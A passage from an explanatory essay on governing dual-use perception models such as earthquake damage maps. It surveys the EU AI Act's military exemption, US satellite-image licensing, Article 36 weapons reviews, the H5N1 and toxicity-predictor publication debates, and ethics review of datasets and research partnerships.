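The EU's AI Act regulates AI products by risk, with the strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Article 2 Scope*, it does not apply to systems "where and in so far" companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" matters most for a model with two kinds of user. The European Union's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage that accompanies the Act, works through the combinations:

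| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a damage model only to armies | No |
| It sells the same model to armies and relief agencies | Yes, to the company |
| An army uses a damage model that a company sold for relief | Not to the army's use |
| A relief agency takes over a military damage model | Yes, and the agency must make sure the model complies |

A company cannot escape the EU AI Act by winning one defence contract, but the Act does not cover a separate military version that the company sells only to armies. The Act also applies to foreign developers whose systems produce output used in the EU, so it could cover an American lab that maps earthquake damage in Italy for Italian officials.

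The Act places few requirements on some of the systems it covers. Its high-risk list includes systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services, so a damage model that ranks streets for rescue teams might have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A model that counts damaged homes to plan tent deliveries probably wouldn't. The Act places no duties on a strike planner who uses the same model to rank buildings for a second attack, although a mistake there can also kill people.

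These requirements have also not taken effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or must meet its transparency rules.

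Recital 24 justifies the exemption on the grounds that member states keep responsibility for their own security and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. The second ground has some merit, since the laws of war already govern whether an attack is legal. But they contain nothing like a product standard, and no treaty requires an army to measure how often a damage model is wrong in a new city before using it there.

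A post on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, points out that it is hard to tell national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. A border force might use the same drone and person detector to find lost migrants and to watch for armed infiltrators. The post also says EU judges might narrow the exemption to fit earlier rulings. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied to telecom companies when a government ordered them to keep data for national security.

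### Licences for private satellites

Governments have more control over the images that go into a model. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to authorise and supervise it, as Villanueva notes. The United States does this through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses private imaging satellites.

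Since 2020 NOAA has sorted private imaging satellites into three tiers according to who else sells comparable images. If foreign companies do, the operator's licence has few conditions. If only other American companies do, the operator must also be able to obey a "limited-operations directive", a temporary order to stop collecting or distributing images of an area. Satellites whose images nobody else can match can face further conditions. The reasoning is that an order to American firms achieves little when a customer can buy the same picture from a foreign company.

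The US government has always found ways to limit commercial satellite images without a formal order. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, a US intelligence agency paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite in orbit. In 2026 the government asked Planet and other companies to hold back their images. With a purchase or a request, there is no order for a newspaper or an aid group to challenge, so the government avoids a possible court case over press freedom.

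The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, bars NOAA from licensing images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. For many years regulators set the limit at 2 metres per pixel and applied it to the Palestinian territories too. Airbus began selling images with pixels of about half a metre in the early 2010s. Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, Oxford researchers who study archaeological sites from the air, pressed NOAA to recognise this, and in July 2020 it lowered the limit to 40 centimetres. A house 10 metres square, which had covered 25 pixels, could now cover 625. Before the change, people documenting demolished homes in Gaza and the West Bank had worked for years with blurred American images while sharper foreign ones were on sale.

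Regulators could apply this test to perception models and restrict only those that beat what is freely available abroad. A builder should make the same comparison with the best public backbone before leaving out a class. The test would avoid pointless restrictions, but someone would have to keep the comparison up to date. NOAA took years to do so for pixel size, which is a single number, and models have no equivalent measure. TerraMind matched OlmoEarth at finding ships on radar images but not on optical ones, so the result of the test would depend on the sensor and the task.

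Satellite licences also stop at the operator. A company that buys images and runs a detector on them needs no licence from NOAA.

Countries outside a war may have even less reason to restrict such companies. Article 8 of Hague Convention V, from 1907, does not require a neutral state to stop warring parties from using privately owned telegraph and telephone lines on its territory. Villanueva considers the argument that satellite images are a modern equivalent. The comparison fits a supplier of plain archive images best. It weakens when a company labels aircraft on a runway, because the company is then producing new information, while a telegraph company only carried other people's messages.

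### Article 36 and a model that an army adopts later

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty belongs to the state, so a builder who made a damage model for relief agencies has no obligation under Article 36, even if an army later uses the model.

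The army must still review weapons that use civilian technology. The treaty mentions acquisition and adoption as well as development, and the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons that a state buys ready-made and existing weapons that it modifies. The harder question is whether a perception model is a weapon, means or method of warfare at all. A detector that steers a missile to its target clearly belongs in the review of the missile. A damage map on a planner's screen does not fire a weapon, and a state could reasonably treat it like a weather forecast or a paper map.

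Klonowska (2022) argued in *Article 36* for a wider reading that includes AI systems that support decisions to attack. The strike on the school at Minab is a strong argument for that reading. Some staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much before the strike, and a legal review before adoption could have considered how the system treated old database entries. The Protocol does not bind the United States, but the United States has its own policy of reviewing weapons.

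If a state did review a damage model, poor accuracy alone would seldom make it unlawful, but reviewers could attach conditions to its use. A sensible condition would be to forbid ordering a second strike based on the map alone, because "intact" labels are often wrong in places that an army has already hit. Fine-tuning makes such conditions hard to maintain. Gapp and colleagues changed their model's performance in Ukraine in under an hour, and it is unclear how much change makes a model new under Article 36.

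Only a minority of states are known to carry out reviews systematically, and they usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can rarely check them. The model's builder can at least make an honest review easier by publishing error rates for each location and image type.

An army's adoption of a model can also affect whether the builder's own property is a lawful target. According to the Lieber Institute, an object can become a military objective because of its intended future use, and a contract for military use of a data centre's equipment can be enough evidence of that intention. An attack would still have to bring a definite military advantage, and destroying one server might not do so if the same data is stored on several others.

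### Bird flu and the list of dangerous pathogens

Biologists had their own dispute over publication in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, had separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use in place of humans. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for. Critics feared the papers would help someone start a pandemic.

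Fouchier had submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, at first for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

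Redaction proved impractical because health officials in countries with infected poultry needed the details, and the government had no system for deciding who could have them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. The board then read revised versions, which made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. In March it approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

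The Dutch government also held that, under the predecessor of the EU's current dual-use regulation, Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to Science. He applied under protest and received one. In 2013 a Dutch court rejected the argument that the work was basic research and therefore exempt, and in 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside without settling the question.

The US government also changed its rules for research it funds. A March 2012 policy required agencies to look for projects that involved any of 15 named pathogens and toxins and any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to spread. A second policy, in 2014, made universities responsible for reviewing such projects. The government stopped funding some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses from October 2014 to December 2017, then replaced the pause with a special review.

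In May 2024 the White House science office combined these rules into one policy with a much longer list of pathogens. The policy required scientists to make the first assessment of their own projects, and encouraged but did not require institutions to consider computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days and suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The deadline passed that September without a replacement.

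The 2012 list worked fairly well as a filter. Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment make 105 combinations, and a grant officer can tell from a proposal whether it involves one of them. Few laboratories can handle such pathogens safely, and most of those in the United States depend on public money that the government can withhold. Even so, the H5N1 review came after the experiments, when the only remaining decision was whether to publish the results.

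### A toxicity predictor in reverse

An example from chemistry is closer to perception models because the tool was a prediction model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to propose new drug molecules, with a second model that predicted toxicity so that the first would avoid harmful candidates. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its researchers made the system favor toxic molecules instead. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that in under six hours the system proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team made none of the molecules and withheld the details.

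A list like those used for pathogens would not have caught the project, because its subject was drug safety. The harmful user needed the same score as the honest one but looked for results at the opposite end of the scale, much as a strike planner and a relief team look for opposite values on the same damage map.

But someone has to make a predicted molecule before it can be used as a weapon, and the Chemical Weapons Convention controls many of the ingredients. Most of the 40,000 molecules may not be toxic, since nobody tested them. A damage map needs no such step, so inspectors have no later point at which to intervene. Armed forces already have the weapons and use the map only to decide where to aim or whether to fire again.

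Urbina and colleagues recommended, among other things, that companies offer sensitive models through a hosted service so they can control access. This is a reasonable tradeoff for toxicity models, since most drug companies can work online, but rescue teams often have no connection after an earthquake.

### Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, some of which now review the ethics of submitted papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. Technical reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. The organisers can ask for changes or, in rare cases, reject the paper.

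Such a review catches some problems well, such as missing consent from people in a dataset, but it is poorly suited to judging a damage model. A truthful description of xBD as a disaster relief project could have answered every question, and a reviewer with a few pages to read would have had no reason to guess who might download the images. Researchers also usually post their papers online before the conference decides, so rejecting a paper doesn't withdraw it.

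The volume of submissions also makes ethics review difficult. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. If reviewers referred 5% of them and each paper needed two ethics reviewers, the organisers would have to arrange more than 2,000 extra reviews within a few weeks, by people who knew something about targeting as well as machine learning.

University ethics boards in the United States review research on human subjects, and a satellite picture of a roof normally involves none. Federal rules also tell the boards not to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study among the risks they weigh, which excludes what an army might do with a model.

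A list of forbidden subjects for image recognition would face all these difficulties and would also be hard to limit. Reviewers can single out a dangerous virus by name, but perception research deals with roofs, roads, vehicles and people, and almost every useful model detects at least one of them. A list that included these subjects would cover most of the field, while one limited to tanks and missile launchers would have missed xBD.

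### Reviewing datasets and partnerships

Datasets and partnerships are better subjects for review because they are fewer and leave records. Hundreds of teams can build on one dataset, so a decision about it has more effect than a decision about any one of their papers. A contract or grant shows who pays, who supplies the images and who gets special rights to the results, which readers of the finished paper often don't know.

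A dataset from Duke University shows what can go wrong without such a check. In 2014 researchers used eight campus cameras to record more than 2,000 people, many of them students, to help computers follow a person from one camera to the next. The US Army Research Office helped fund the work. The university's ethics board had approved a plan, but the team departed from it by filming outdoors and, in 2016, putting the data online for anyone to download. Users included researchers with links to Chinese surveillance companies and military institutions. Duke took the data down in 2019 after the artist Adam Harvey and the Financial Times drew attention to it. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that copies and altered versions were still circulating and that researchers were still using them. A check before release would therefore have prevented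 much more harm than the withdrawal did.

Stanford University has tried an early review of this kind, though not one aimed at military use. Before receiving any money, applicants for certain AI grants had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and society review* that a panel examined 41 proposals in the first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports from a small group and don't show that any harm was avoided.

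A panel reviewing xBD in 2018 could have asked why the Defense Innovation Unit wanted the dataset, what rights it would get, and whether the labels should separate four levels of damage or only two. The panel would probably have approved the project, and rightly, since Californian officials were using the resulting model in their wildfire response two years later. But it could have required the team to state the defence funding and likely military uses in the dataset's documentation, so that an aid agency later adopting a model trained on xBD would know about both.

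Partnership rules can also be too blunt. Dozens of German universities have a "civil clause" that commits them to research for peaceful purposes. A strict reading could stop a university from helping army engineers find landmines, much as a licence that bars all military users does. Bavaria went to the other extreme in 2024 and banned its universities from adopting such clauses. Reviewers who vet partners can start to suspect people because of their nationality. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it had treated scientists of Chinese origin unfairly.

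Companies face little research review because no grant committee approves their datasets. An army that buys or supplies data can impose its own review, and so can an aid agency that chooses a vendor. If a company has no such partner, its managers decide for themselves, as does anyone who downloads a public dataset without telling its makers.
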